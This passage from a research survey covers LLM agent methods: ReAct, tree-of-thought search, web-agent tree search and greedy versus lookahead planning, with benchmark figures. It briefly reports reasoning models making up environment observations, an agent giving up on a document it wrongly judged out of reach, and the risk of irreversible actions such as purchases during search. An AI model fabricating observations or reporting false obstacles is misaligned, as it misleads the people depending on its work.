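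The evidence on where to place the thoughts is also fairly good. Four of the five models (three of the four in the 2024 version) did better with all the reasoning at the front. Claude dropped from 56.6% to 50%, but that is only four games out of 60, well within the noise. However, the prompts still included the reasoning, and in ALFWorld an agent can plan everything before its first move except where to find the object. Bhambri and colleagues note that this would not work in an environment that keeps changing.

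The claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters is much weaker. With placebo thoughts, Claude fell from 56.6% to 30%, or from 34 games to 18. GPT-3.5 Instruct also fell, from 50.7% to 41%, although the paper's 2024 version had reported a ReAct score of 44.7%, which would make that drop small. These were the only two models that did better with ReAct than with acting alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the later GPT-4 did worse with ReAct than without thoughts, so placebo thoughts had little benefit to remove. The results are therefore consistent with a simpler reading, that the content matters for the models that can use it.

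The harness may also explain some of the low scores. Bhambri and colleagues report that after a thought, the next command was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and about 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt because it wrapped its commands in explanations that the harness could not parse. They chose not to write a more forgiving harness, to treat all the models alike. On WebShop, no model scored above 8% with any prompt, which is too low to compare the prompts.

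### The same test on newer models

GPT-4o does well on ALFWorld with other harnesses. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) compared ReAct with acting alone for four models on all 134 games, and *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) did the same for another set of models on 55 games.

| Model | Games | Action only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
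| Llama 3.1 8B | 134 | 21.6% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 134 | 53.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 134 | 43.3% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 134 | 76.1% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 76.4% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55 | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55 | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 55 | 94.5% | 89.1% |

Writing thoughts helped in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was a reasoning model, which won only three fewer games when it wrote thoughts. This would make sense if a reasoning model already does most of this thinking without being asked.

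Kim and colleagues also tested an agent that reasons once, before its first action, and then only acts. On ALFWorld, it matched or beat ReAct with all four models. They agree with the critics that ALFWorld doesn't require reasoning throughout, but they found that some reasoning helps. In ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 27.5% of tasks with ReAct but only 14.7% with just an opening plan. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to weaker models struggling to remember and follow a plan.

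The content of the thoughts also matters. When Kim and colleagues asked for thoughts about the agent's current state in relation to its goal, instead of its next action, Llama 3.1 8B's score on ALFWorld rose from 29.1% to 60.5% and GPT-4o's rose from 85.1% to 93.3%.

They also measured how thoughts affect the choice of action, using entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many actions and zero when it puts all of it on one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If those figures use natural logarithms, the change is like going from three or four equally likely actions to little more than one. In a game about heating an apple, a relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable commands, but a wrong thought moved it towards bad ones. Yao and colleagues had already shown the same influence in a failing run. After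 a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, the agent finished the task.

The best explanation of why ReAct works is probably that a thought turns something only implicit in a long history, such as "I have the knife but haven't cleaned it", into a sentence just before the next choice. The model then relies on that sentence more than on the history, so a wrong sentence does more harm than none. Kim and colleagues found games that only the ReAct agent failed, even with GPT-4o. In one run, the agent was looking for a bar of soap, put back a soap bottle it had taken from a cabinet, and then tried to search the same cabinet again.

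Thoughts help less on tasks that need little planning. In Zhou and colleagues' WebShop test, three of the four models did better without them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70.9% with thoughts and 87.3% without, a difference of nine tasks out of 55. Both scores are far above the 59.6% that human experts reached, so the tasks were probably easier than those of 2022 or the set-up was more helpful.

The dependence on exemplars has weakened but not disappeared. When Zhou and colleagues removed all the exemplars from the ALFWorld prompt, GPT-4o's score fell from 89.1% to 5.5%. The reasoning models fell less, DeepSeek-R1 from 83.6% to 63.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 89.1% to 70.9%. Some of the drop must come from not knowing the right form for a command, which is hard to guess without an example.

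### Why the loop has lasted

The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the alternation of reasoning and action a canonical control loop for prompted agents. New work often starts from this loop. For example, Simhadri's *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* takes a ReAct-style agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and measures whether additions such as repeated sampling and self-correction are worth the extra tokens.

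Part of the reason is that the loop is simple. The harness only has to run commands and pass back the results, so the same loop works for a kitchen game, a web shop or a command line. Since 2022, users have also removed the exemplars, which critics found the most fragile part. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) instructs its ALFWorld agent to think, act, observe and repeat, and lists the available commands in every turn, so the agent doesn't need exemplars to learn the syntax. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026) likewise uses one ReAct protocol, with a short instruction for each task, in five environments.

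Developers also now train models to work this way. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a family of models that alternate between reasoning and calling tools and, as in the original ReAct, keep their earlier reasoning in the context on later turns. When the developers removed that reasoning, performance fell, most of all on long searches and software engineering. *DeepTool* (2026) also reports a drop on all seven of its benchmarks, and suggests that an agent without its earlier thoughts has to keep reconstructing its plan from the tool results.

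Acting seems to contribute more than thinking, at least on some tasks. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tests an agent on visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. The full agent solved 57.50% of them. Without its scratchpad for thoughts, it solved 51.75% at 32% lower cost. A single call with chain-of-thought prompting solved 30.00%. Most of the agent's advantage over the single call therefore came from splitting up the work and running code to check the proposed rules.

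Reasoning can also lead an agent to skip useful actions or perform them less well. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes agents that got a calculation wrong by reasoning through it when they could have run code. One agent concluded that an online document was out of reach and gave up without searching for it. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) found that turning on thinking for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 in robot-like tasks improved perception and planning but lowered success on precise movements, such as navigation and alignment.

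Zhou and colleagues saw an extreme form of this in the reasoning models of early 2025. Some wrote out a whole series of actions at once and made up the observations that would follow. An agent that does this is only doing chain-of-thought reasoning, because it gets no real information from the environment.

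## How does tree-of-thought prompting search, and what does the search depend on?

In chain-of-thought and ReAct prompting, the model writes a single sequence of steps and commits to each one as it goes. In tree-of-thought prompting, a program asks the model for several possible next steps, has it score them, and continues only from the best. Yao, Yu and colleagues took the idea for *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) from Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s began studying problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions.

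### The parts of the search

Each node in the tree is a state, $s = [x, z_1, \dots, z_i]$, containing the problem $x$ and the thoughts written so far. Anyone who uses the method has to make four choices.

The search depends partly on the size of a thought. A thought should be small enough for the model to write several good and different candidates, but big enough for the model to judge whether a candidate helps. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too big to write well. In an arithmetic puzzle a thought can be one equation, and in a crossword it can be one word.

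The search also depends on the generator, which produces the candidate thoughts. It can send the model the same prompt several times, which works when thoughts are long and come out differently each time. For short thoughts, it can prompt the model for a list of options in one reply, which avoids duplicates.

The state evaluator then scores the results. In the original method, this is the same model with a different prompt. It can rate each state on its own, with a number or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or compare several states and vote for the most promising. Voting suits tasks such as writing a coherent passage, where partial solutions are hard to score.

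The remaining choice is the search order. Breadth-first search works level by level:

1. Start with one state, the problem itself.
2. For each state in hand, ask the model for up to $k$ next thoughts, and add each one to the state to make a new state.
3. Score all the new states.
4. Keep the $b$ best and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the thoughts are complete, then write the answer from the best state.

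The number $b$ is the breadth. Each round scores at most $b \times k$ states, so the work grows only linearly with the number of steps. But the search does not backtrack, so it never returns to a discarded state. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, identifies this procedure as beam search, a standard algorithm.

Depth-first search does backtrack. It follows the most promising thought as far as it can, and returns to the previous state when the score drops too low:

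```
explore(state, depth):
    if depth > limit: record the answer and return
    for each next thought, most promising first:
        new_state = state + thought
        if score(new_state) > threshold:
            explore(new_state, depth + 1)
```

If a state scores below the threshold, the search skips everything that would have followed from it. This is called pruning, and it saves a lot of work when the score is right.

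### Making 24

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to get 24, using each number once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Each thought is one equation, so the tree is three steps deep. The table shows part of the search, with the verdicts an error-free evaluator would give.

| Step | Thought | Numbers left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Keep |
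| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Impossible, so prune |
| 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | Keep |
| 3 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | Solved |

The pruned branch looks plausible, since 10, 13 and 13 are about the right size and 10 + 13 = 23 is only one short of 24. The evaluator has to try combinations to find out that they can't make 24, which is a small amount of lookahead. Yao and colleagues' prompt asks for a few of these trials, along with common sense about numbers that are too big or too small.

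In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a chain of thought that starts with 4 + 9 can no longer reach 24. Yao and colleagues tested the May 2023 version of GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games, using three ratings for each state in the tree search. About 60% of GPT-4's chains of thought had failed by the end of the first equation.

| Method | Games solved |
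|---|---|
| Answer directly | 7.3% |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.0% |
| Vote over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree, breadth 1 | 45% |
| Tree, breadth 5 | 74% |

"Best of 100" counts a game as solved if any of the 100 attempts is correct. This requires a way to recognise a correct answer, which is easy here because a program can check the arithmetic. The fairest comparison for the 74% is therefore 49%, not 4%. The 74% may also depend on the set-up. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites a later test in which GPT-4 with tree-of-thought prompting solved only 41% of 100 randomly chosen games.

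The tree generated about 5,500 tokens per game, fewer than the 6,700 for 100 chains, but it cost more, at $0.74 against $0.47. Most of the extra cost comes from prompt tokens, since every request to propose or rate a step carries its own prompt. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) reports that the tree used 19,200 tokens per game with prompts included. Across tasks, Yao and colleagues expect a tree to need 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens as a single chain.

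### When the evaluator is wrong

Even at breadth 1, where the search keeps only one state at a time, the tree solved 45% of games. At that breadth, it differs from a chain mainly in that the model proposes several steps and the evaluator picks one. Much of the gain must therefore come from how well the evaluator chooses.

Yao and colleagues tested tree-of-thought prompting on twenty 5 × 5 crosswords, using GPT-4 and a depth-first search of up to 100 steps. After each word, the evaluator checked whether every remaining clue still had a possible answer, and pruned the state if one didn't.

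| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |
| Tree, if it had output the best state it reached | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |

Pruning and backtracking both helped a lot. But GPT-4 didn't recognise some rare words in the crosswords, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum", so the evaluator sometimes rejected a correct board. Without pruning, the search reached the solutions to three puzzles that the full method never solved, but it output only one correct solution in total because it couldn't reliably tell which of the boards it had reached was right.

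The evaluator matters because it stands in for the step-by-step signal that a sparse reward lacks. Azarmehr and colleagues show how much such a signal can reduce the number of steps a language model must generate. In their example, each new step has a one-in-two chance of being right, and a wrong step leads to a dead end. A single chain gets through $n$ steps with probability $1/2^n$, so solving a 20-step problem takes about a million chains. A search that can recognise a dead end and return to the last good state needs only $2n$ steps on average, or 40 for the same problem.

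They also prove that a wide tree isn't necessary. If the evaluator knows exactly how many more steps each state needs on average, the best strategy is to keep only the best state, generate from it until a better one appears, and then move to that one. A version that uses estimated scores solved 81% of Game of 24 problems, compared with 74% for the original tree, and used about 20% fewer tokens.

Real evaluators can only estimate these values. Azarmehr and colleagues show that the search stays efficient if the errors are random and independent, because the evaluator can rate a state repeatedly and average out the errors. If the errors can occur in any pattern, even small ones can make every efficient search fail. GPT-4's mistake about "agend" is closer to the second case, since a model that fails to recognize a word will probably fail on the next attempt too.

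### How accurate must the evaluator be?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how tree search depends on the accuracy of its evaluator, which they call a discriminator, in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* Using CodeLlama-13B to generate database queries and short Python programs, they compared tree search with re-ranking, in which the generator writes several complete programs and the evaluator picks the one it scores highest. To control accuracy, they built an artificial evaluator that knew the right answer and then reversed its score at a chosen rate.

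Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the evaluator was at most 80% accurate, and did better only at about 90%. Real models were mostly less accurate than that. Given one correct and one incorrect query, GPT-4 Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 64% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. However, GPT-4 Turbo reached 93.8% on grade-school maths.

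Feedback from the environment helped much more than a better prompt could have. In half of the CodeLlama errors examined, the model had preferred a query that didn't run. Showing the evaluator the result of running each query raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to about 90%. Even then, tree search didn't beat re-ranking by a significant margin. On Spider, one of the two sets of database questions, tree search scored 66.0%, against 67.0% for re-ranking. On Bird, the other set, it scored 22.7% against 22.3%, and took 263 seconds per question instead of 18. When the evaluator gave a wrong partial query a high score, the search committed to it and explored few alternatives.

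A second study from the same year seems to point the other way. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, varied the size of the generator and the evaluator separately. On the Game of 24, with open models of 2, 8 and 70 billion parameters, they found:

| Generator | Answer directly | Chain-of-thought | Tree, 2B evaluator | Tree, 8B evaluator | Tree, 70B evaluator |
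|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 2.3% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 70B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 33.4% | 33.8% |

With the small generator, tree search did worse than asking for the answer directly. With the large one, replacing the 8B evaluator with a model almost nine times its size added less than half a point. They conclude that larger models are much better at generating steps but hardly better at judging them. Yao and colleagues had seen signs of this earlier, when GPT-4 as generator and GPT-3.5 as evaluator solved 64% of games, while the reverse solved 31%.

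These results are consistent with the need for a good evaluator. The large generator lost nearly all of its gain when paired with the 2B evaluator, so the evaluator has to reach some minimum standard, and above that the result depends on the quality of the candidates. Good candidates are also scarce in the Game of 24. In the first two steps, fewer than a quarter of the steps that the models proposed could still lead to 24, and an evaluator can't pick a good step that wasn't proposed. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the tree with single attempts, whereas Chen, White and colleagues used a harder baseline, the best of several attempts.

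All of these models are old, and a current one would surely score higher as an evaluator. But it would also have to catch a much stronger generator's mistakes, which are probably harder to spot.

### Searching a website

The Game of 24 happens entirely in text, so the model can work out the result of any move. Koh, McAleer and colleagues moved the search into a real environment in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024). They tested it on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on working copies of a classified-ads site, a shop and a forum. The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.

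At each step, the agent samples 20 suggestions from the model and takes the five most common actions as branches. It carries out an action and scores the resulting page. To produce the score, GPT-4o receives the task and the screenshots so far and rates the agent 1 if it has succeeded, 0.5 if it is on the right track, and 0 if it has failed. The score is the average of 20 such ratings. The search always continues from the state with the highest score and explores at most five actions ahead. After examining at most 20 states, the agent commits to the best one.

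To see how much the evaluator mattered, they swapped it for others on a subset of 200 tasks.

| Evaluator | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgement | 28.5% |
| LLaVA 34B (an open model), average of 20 | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 | 37.0% |
| The true reward | 43.5% |

GPT-4o achieved about two-thirds of the gain from the true reward. Most of GPT-4o's gain came from averaging its judgements, perhaps because a single judgement can take only three values. In actual use, an agent can't consult the true reward.

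The last row also shows a limit that a better success detector can't remove. Even with the true reward, which never scores a failure as a success, the agent missed more than half the tasks. Because this reward is sparse, the search can use it to decide when to stop but not which page to explore next. The goal often lay outside the small tree that the agent could examine. An evaluator that scored partial progress accurately might do better than the true reward.

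On the full VisualWebArena benchmark, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%. On WebArena, a similar set of 812 tasks, the rate rose from 15.0% to 19.2%. The gain on VisualWebArena was largest for tasks that take a person four to nine actions, where the rate rose from 12.7% to 22.2%. For tasks of ten actions or more, it rose from 10.2% to 14.9%. Koh and colleagues suspect that these longer tasks need deeper trees, which would take more compute. With the settings they used, an agent could already make up to 20 times as many model calls as one without search.

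### Actions that cannot be undone

To explore a second branch, the agent has to return to an earlier page. The browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text already typed, so Koh and colleagues' harness instead stores the actions that led to each page. To go back, it resets the whole website to its starting state and repeats those actions.

This works on a private copy of a website, where the same actions always lead to the same page, but not on a live site, which can't be reset for the agent and where stock or prices may change between visits. Some actions are also final, such as clicking "Buy" in WebShop, which on a real shopping site would also spend someone's money.

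Tree search makes this problem worse because the evaluator scores a page only after the agent has reached it, so an order has already been placed by the time the "order placed" page gets a low score. An agent that tries five actions at every step instead of one also takes many more risky actions. Koh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to recognise destructive actions and block them during search. That would make the search safer, but the agent couldn't explore what follows a blocked action, and the final step of a task is often one the classifier would block.

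The model can also predict what an action would do without carrying it out. For arithmetic or stacking blocks, it can do this in text because the rules are simple and everything is visible. On a website, the result may depend on a database that the agent can't see. In a kitchen, neither a single chain of thought nor a tree of thoughts can locate an egg the agent hasn't seen. Search therefore works best where the environment is easy to reset or copy. Software is the clearest example, because an agent can change some code, run the tests and restore the old version.

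### What a tree adds to a reasoning model

In 2023, the harness had to do the backtracking because the model rarely did. Reasoning models backtrack in their own text. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found abrupt changes of direction in examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o1 and frequent self-checking in examples from DeepSeek-R1. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes how researchers have also trained models directly on written-out searches, including breadth-first and depth-first ones. It reports a theoretical result that how far back a model goes matters. Returning one step may not be enough if the mistake came earlier, and returning too far throws away good work.

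The first reasoning models were only moderately good at this kind of search. In *PEA* (2025), o1 solved 60 of the 100 games of 24 that had been hardest for tree-of-thought prompting, using chain-of-thought prompting alone. In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), o1 solved 73% of an easier set of games but 27% of a harder one. It made no arithmetic mistakes, but often answered that a solvable game had no solution. *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) found that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had similar trouble with trial and error when they couldn't use code.

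Whether it is better to backtrack within one long text or make many separate attempts can depend on the task. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained models on Sudoku and on CountDown, a general form of the Game of 24. One group learned from full depth-first searches, mistakes included, and the other only from correct solutions. Given the same amount of computation, the second group could make many separate attempts at a puzzle, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. Separate attempts worked better on CountDown, and backtracking worked better on Sudoku. On CountDown, the backtracking models had copied the inefficient search in their training examples, while the others found shorter routes. Reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train reasoning models, then improved the backtracking models substantially. The models had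 only 17 and 38 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to large ones.

A tree prompt probably adds little to a late-2026 reasoning model on problems that are entirely in text, since such models already write long Blocksworld plans without one. But none of these studies compares a 2026 reasoning model with and without a tree prompt, so the size of any remaining gain is unknown.

A search program outside the model still has some advantages. It can keep an exact record of what it has tried, which Qin and colleagues suspect their models struggled to do in long texts. It can focus computation on the branches that look best, although *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a misleading score can make the search settle on a branch too early. It can also use checks that the model doesn't have. Sharon found that some of the published systems ran code or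 a simulator to test finished answers, but none computed how far a partial solution was from the goal. They all used a learned estimate instead, usually from a language model, which carries no guarantee.

Backtracking in text does not undo an agent's actions in its environment. A reasoning model can reconsider its plan repeatedly before it clicks "Buy", but afterwards it can only plan from the new situation, unless the harness can reset the site.

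## Does reasoning step by step amount to planning ahead?

An agent can reason before every action and still choose badly if its reasoning covers only the next step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that chain-of-thought and ReAct agents have this problem. They call step-by-step reasoning a greedy policy, one that always takes whatever looks best now, and say that improving it will not turn it into planning.

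### The argument

The argument starts with how the agent chooses. Wang and colleagues assume that a reasoning agent gives each available action $a$ in the current state $s$ a local score $\hat{u}(s,a)$, such as how plausible the action looks as a next step, and takes the action with the highest score:

$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat{u}(s,a)$$

They then point out that this score need not reflect what happens later. An action can score well and still lead nowhere, and if the agent can't undo it, the agent may lose the episode at the first step, however well it reasons afterwards.

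They prove three propositions about this, for environments where every action has one predictable result.

- **Greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad.** Suppose the score prefers action $a$ to action $b$ in some state. Build an environment where $a$ leads to a dead end and $b$ leads to a reward $M$. The agent takes $a$ and earns nothing, and since the score doesn't depend on $M$, the loss can be as large as you like.
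- **A wider search doesn't fix this.** Beam search keeps the $B$ partial plans with the highest total scores. Build an environment with $B+1$ dead ends that each score 1, and one good action that scores 0. The dead ends fill the beam, and the search discards the good action before seeing its reward.
- **One step of lookahead can fix it.** In the environment with $a$ and $b$, let the agent simulate what follows each action and add up the rewards. It finds 0 behind $a$ and $M$ behind $b$, so it takes $b$.

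The proofs are simple and correct, but they are about worst cases. For any local score, someone can build an environment where it fails, but that doesn't establish how often real tasks are like that. The lookahead agent also uses the environment's true rules and rewards, which the greedy agent's score ignores.

How well greedy choice works depends on what the score leaves out. If each action's score equalled the total reward the agent could still earn after taking it, choosing the highest-scoring action at each step would be optimal, because the scores would already account for later steps. A language model's scores probably reflect some of this future reward but not all of it. For example, a model that looks for an egg in the fridge is already choosing an action for what it will probably lead to.

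### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to choose between door L, with a local score of 0.9, and door R, with a local score of 0.4. There is no reward behind L, but behind R the agent earns a reward of 10 on its second step after the door.

In the table, $k$-step lookahead means simulating the door and $k$ further steps. If the simulated rewards are equal, the agent uses its local scores instead.

| Method | What it compares | Choice | Reward |
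|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 | L | 0 |
| Beam of width 1 | Scores of 0.9 and 0.4; keeps only L | L | 0 |
| One-step lookahead | Rewards of 0 and 0, then the scores | L | 0 |
| Two-step lookahead | Rewards of 0 and 10 | R | 10 |

A beam of width 2 would keep both doors, but it would drop R if there were one more door like L. One-step lookahead fails here because the reward is one step too far away, and it works in Wang and colleagues' proof only because they put the reward one step behind the door.

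They also prove a general version of this limit. Suppose the agent simulates $m$ steps for each decision, counting the action itself, in a task of $H$ steps whose largest single reward is $R_{\max}$. Then there are environments where it falls short of the best possible total by at least

$$R_{\max} \times \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{m+1} \right\rfloor$$

The proof uses a series of forks, each with its reward just past the last step the agent can simulate. An agent that simulates five steps ahead in a 50-step task can miss eight such rewards.

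When reward is sparse, looking a few steps ahead may not help an agent early in a task. In the egg run, the only reward came with the tenth action. An agent that simulated three steps beyond each action would first see that reward when choosing the seventh, opening the microwave. By then it would already have found the egg without help from lookahead.

### Tests on knowledge graphs

Wang and colleagues tested the argument on questions about a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things. To find out where a film's director was born, an agent has to choose the link from the film to the director, then the link from the director to the birthplace. The agent was given part of the graph that always contained a path to the answer, so its failures came from its choices. Questions in one set, WebQSP, mostly need one or two links, while those in the harder CWQ set typically need two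 to four.

They compared greedy choice, beam search with width 8, two-step lookahead and their own method, FLARE, which simulates several futures for each action and is described below. As the questions needed more links, accuracy fell quickly with greedy choice and beam search and more slowly with lookahead.

They also looked for traps, which are first steps that score among the best but lead to a much worse outcome than another option. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, with CWQ in the last three columns.

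| Method | Correct, CWQ | Correct, WebQSP | Fell into a trap at step 1 | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 46.9% | 73.8% | 56.3% | 1.6 | 5.2% |
| Beam search | 51.3% | 77.1% | 72.4% | 2.0 | 11.1% |
| Lookahead | 52.7% | 77.9% | 24.7% | 2.8 | 21.4% |
| FLARE | 58.1% | 85.6% | 17.8% | 3.4 | 29.6% |

All the strategies did about equally well when the researchers forced the agent to take a correct first step, and all of them failed when it was forced into a trap. The researchers conclude that early mistakes cause most of the damage.

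The rest of the table fits that conclusion less well. Beam search fell into more traps than greedy choice but answered more questions, and lookahead avoided most of the traps but gained only about a point over beam search. The high trap rates for greedy choice and beam search also partly reflect how traps are defined, since a trap must score well and these methods choose by score.

FLARE's gains are larger. Across four models and two agent frameworks, it raised average accuracy over greedy choice from 59.8% to 71.8% on CWQ and from 78.2% to 89.9% on WebQSP. On CWQ, Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE matched GPT-4o with greedy choice in one framework and scored five points higher in the other. But these tasks are short. FLARE looks three steps ahead, which covers the whole path for most questions, so the tests don't show how well it would do when the answer is 30 steps away.

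### Can a chain of thought look ahead?

In these tests, "reasoning" meant taking the option with the best local score. A free chain of thought is much less restrictive, because a model can write "door L probably leads nowhere, so try R" before it chooses. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) explains that written partial results can also support a search, in which the next step depends on what has been found so far.

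So the premise that reasoning is greedy isn't true by definition and has to be tested. The long Blocksworld plans that reasoning models now write are limited evidence against this premise, because a model can produce them by unstacking every tower and then rebuilding, a fixed procedure that needs no lookahead. The optimal plans that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes found are better evidence, because finding the shortest plan requires thinking about later moves.

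Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested the premise more directly. They had 27 models play each other at four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, they used GPT-5 to turn each reasoning trace into a tree of the moves and replies the model considered.

The models looked only a short way ahead. On average, the deepest line they considered in a turn was 1.78 moves long, counting both players' moves, compared with four to six for human players in earlier research. Models that considered more moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for how many first moves a model considered.

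The researchers then tried to predict each model's choice from its tree. One predictor worked backwards from the ends of the tree, assuming that each side picks its best reply, as a chess program does. A short-sighted predictor judged only the position straight after each candidate move. The short-sighted predictor did better for every model, and where the two disagreed, it alone was right 1,236 times, against 512 for the other. When the researchers cut paragraphs out of the reasoning, they also found that the choice of move depended mostly on the shallow parts.

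This supports a weaker version of Wang and colleagues' premise. The models wrote out lookahead but mostly didn't use it. They did judge the position each move would lead to, so they weren't choosing only by how plausible the next step was. Because the full-tree predictor works backwards, it will overrate a move if the model considered only a weak reply to it, even if the model itself did not.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a similar divide on 1,040 planning questions. Some were about which actions are possible now, or what an action would change. Others were about whether a situation can ever be reached, or what must happen at some point in every successful plan. Larger models and chain-of-thought prompting improved answers to the first kind but hardly helped with the second. In the best-fitting statistical model, the two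 abilities are multiplied together, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other.

They also gave the models a scratchpad with separate files for situations still to explore, situations already visited, dead ends and possible answers, which is close to a written-out tree search. Seven of the eight models that could use the scratchpad did no better with it than with chain-of-thought. All the models had open weights and at most 27 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

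*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also reports that models plan only a short way ahead. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the final answer partway through a chain of thought. On tasks that need explicit steps, the probes did well only near the end. The same result would appear if the model were working out its plan in the text, so it's poor evidence that the finished text contains no plan.

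Reasoning step by step can involve planning, because a chain of thought lets a model look ahead. But the models in the four-in-a-row tests still chose their moves mainly by first impressions.

Training may make an agent's initial judgment of an action reflect more of that action's later consequences. On ALFWorld, Wang and colleagues report scores of 61.3% for ReAct, 77.8% for ReAct with FLARE, and 77.4% for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which does no explicit search when it acts.

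### Monte Carlo tree search

FLARE and several other methods use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures a little at a time. Each time it simulates a future, it uses the result to update its estimate of every choice that led there. This is called value backup, and it is what lets a reward behind door R change the agent's opinion of door R. Each round has four steps:

1. Selection: start from the current state and follow the most promising branch to the edge of the tree.
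2. Expansion: add a new action there.
3. Simulation: play on from the new state, traditionally with random moves, and note the result.
4. Backup: add the result to the total for every action on the path, and add one to each action's visit count.

To select a branch, the search scores each action $i$ by its average result plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried:

$$\frac{v_i}{c_i} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln c_p}{c_i}}$$

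Here $v_i$ is the action's total so far, $c_i$ is its visit count, $c_p$ is the visit count of the state it starts from, and $C$ sets the size of the bonus.

In the two-door example, with the reward rescaled to 1 and $C = 1.4$, the search tries L in round one and gets 0. In round two it tries R, and the simulation reaches the reward. L now scores 1.17 and R scores 2.17, and the local scores of 0.9 and 0.4 no longer affect the choice, so the search picks R in round three. If every simulation through R reaches the reward, it keeps picking R through round six. By round seven, the bonus for L has grown enough that the search tries L again.

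With a sparse reward, random moves almost never reach the goal, so nearly every simulation backs up a zero. Researchers who use the search with language models therefore replace the random parts with a model's judgement. In RAP (Reasoning via Planning, 2023), the model predicts the state each step would lead to, so the search takes place entirely in text. LATS (Language Agent Tree Search, 2024) searches over ReAct-style sequences of thoughts and actions. The agent gets feedback from the environment, reflects on its failures, and uses a model to estimate how promising each state is.

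For each decision, FLARE runs 16 simulations of up to three steps, with at most eight candidate actions in each state. A language model then compares and scores whole simulated futures instead of judging each action in isolation. The agent takes only the first action of the best plan, then searches again from the resulting state. On 200 ALFWorld games with GPT-4o mini, this replanning raised the success rate by about four percentage points over a similar search that committed to its whole plan, which solved 73.5%.

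### Standing in for a late reward

Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, in *SPIRAL*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, deal with sparse reward by having a model supply a score at every step. Their tasks require an agent to plan a series of calls to software tools, and the only true reward comes when the plan is complete. One language model plays three roles in the search:

- The Planner proposes the next action.
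- The Simulator predicts what the tool would return.
- The Critic rates how well the action serves the goal.

The search skips the long random simulation. It looks one step ahead and backs up a mixture of two scores:

$$R_t = \alpha R_{\text{base}} + (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{\text{ref}}$$

$R_{\text{base}}$ is a simple check that the action is valid, $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ is the Critic's rating, and $\alpha$ was 0.5.

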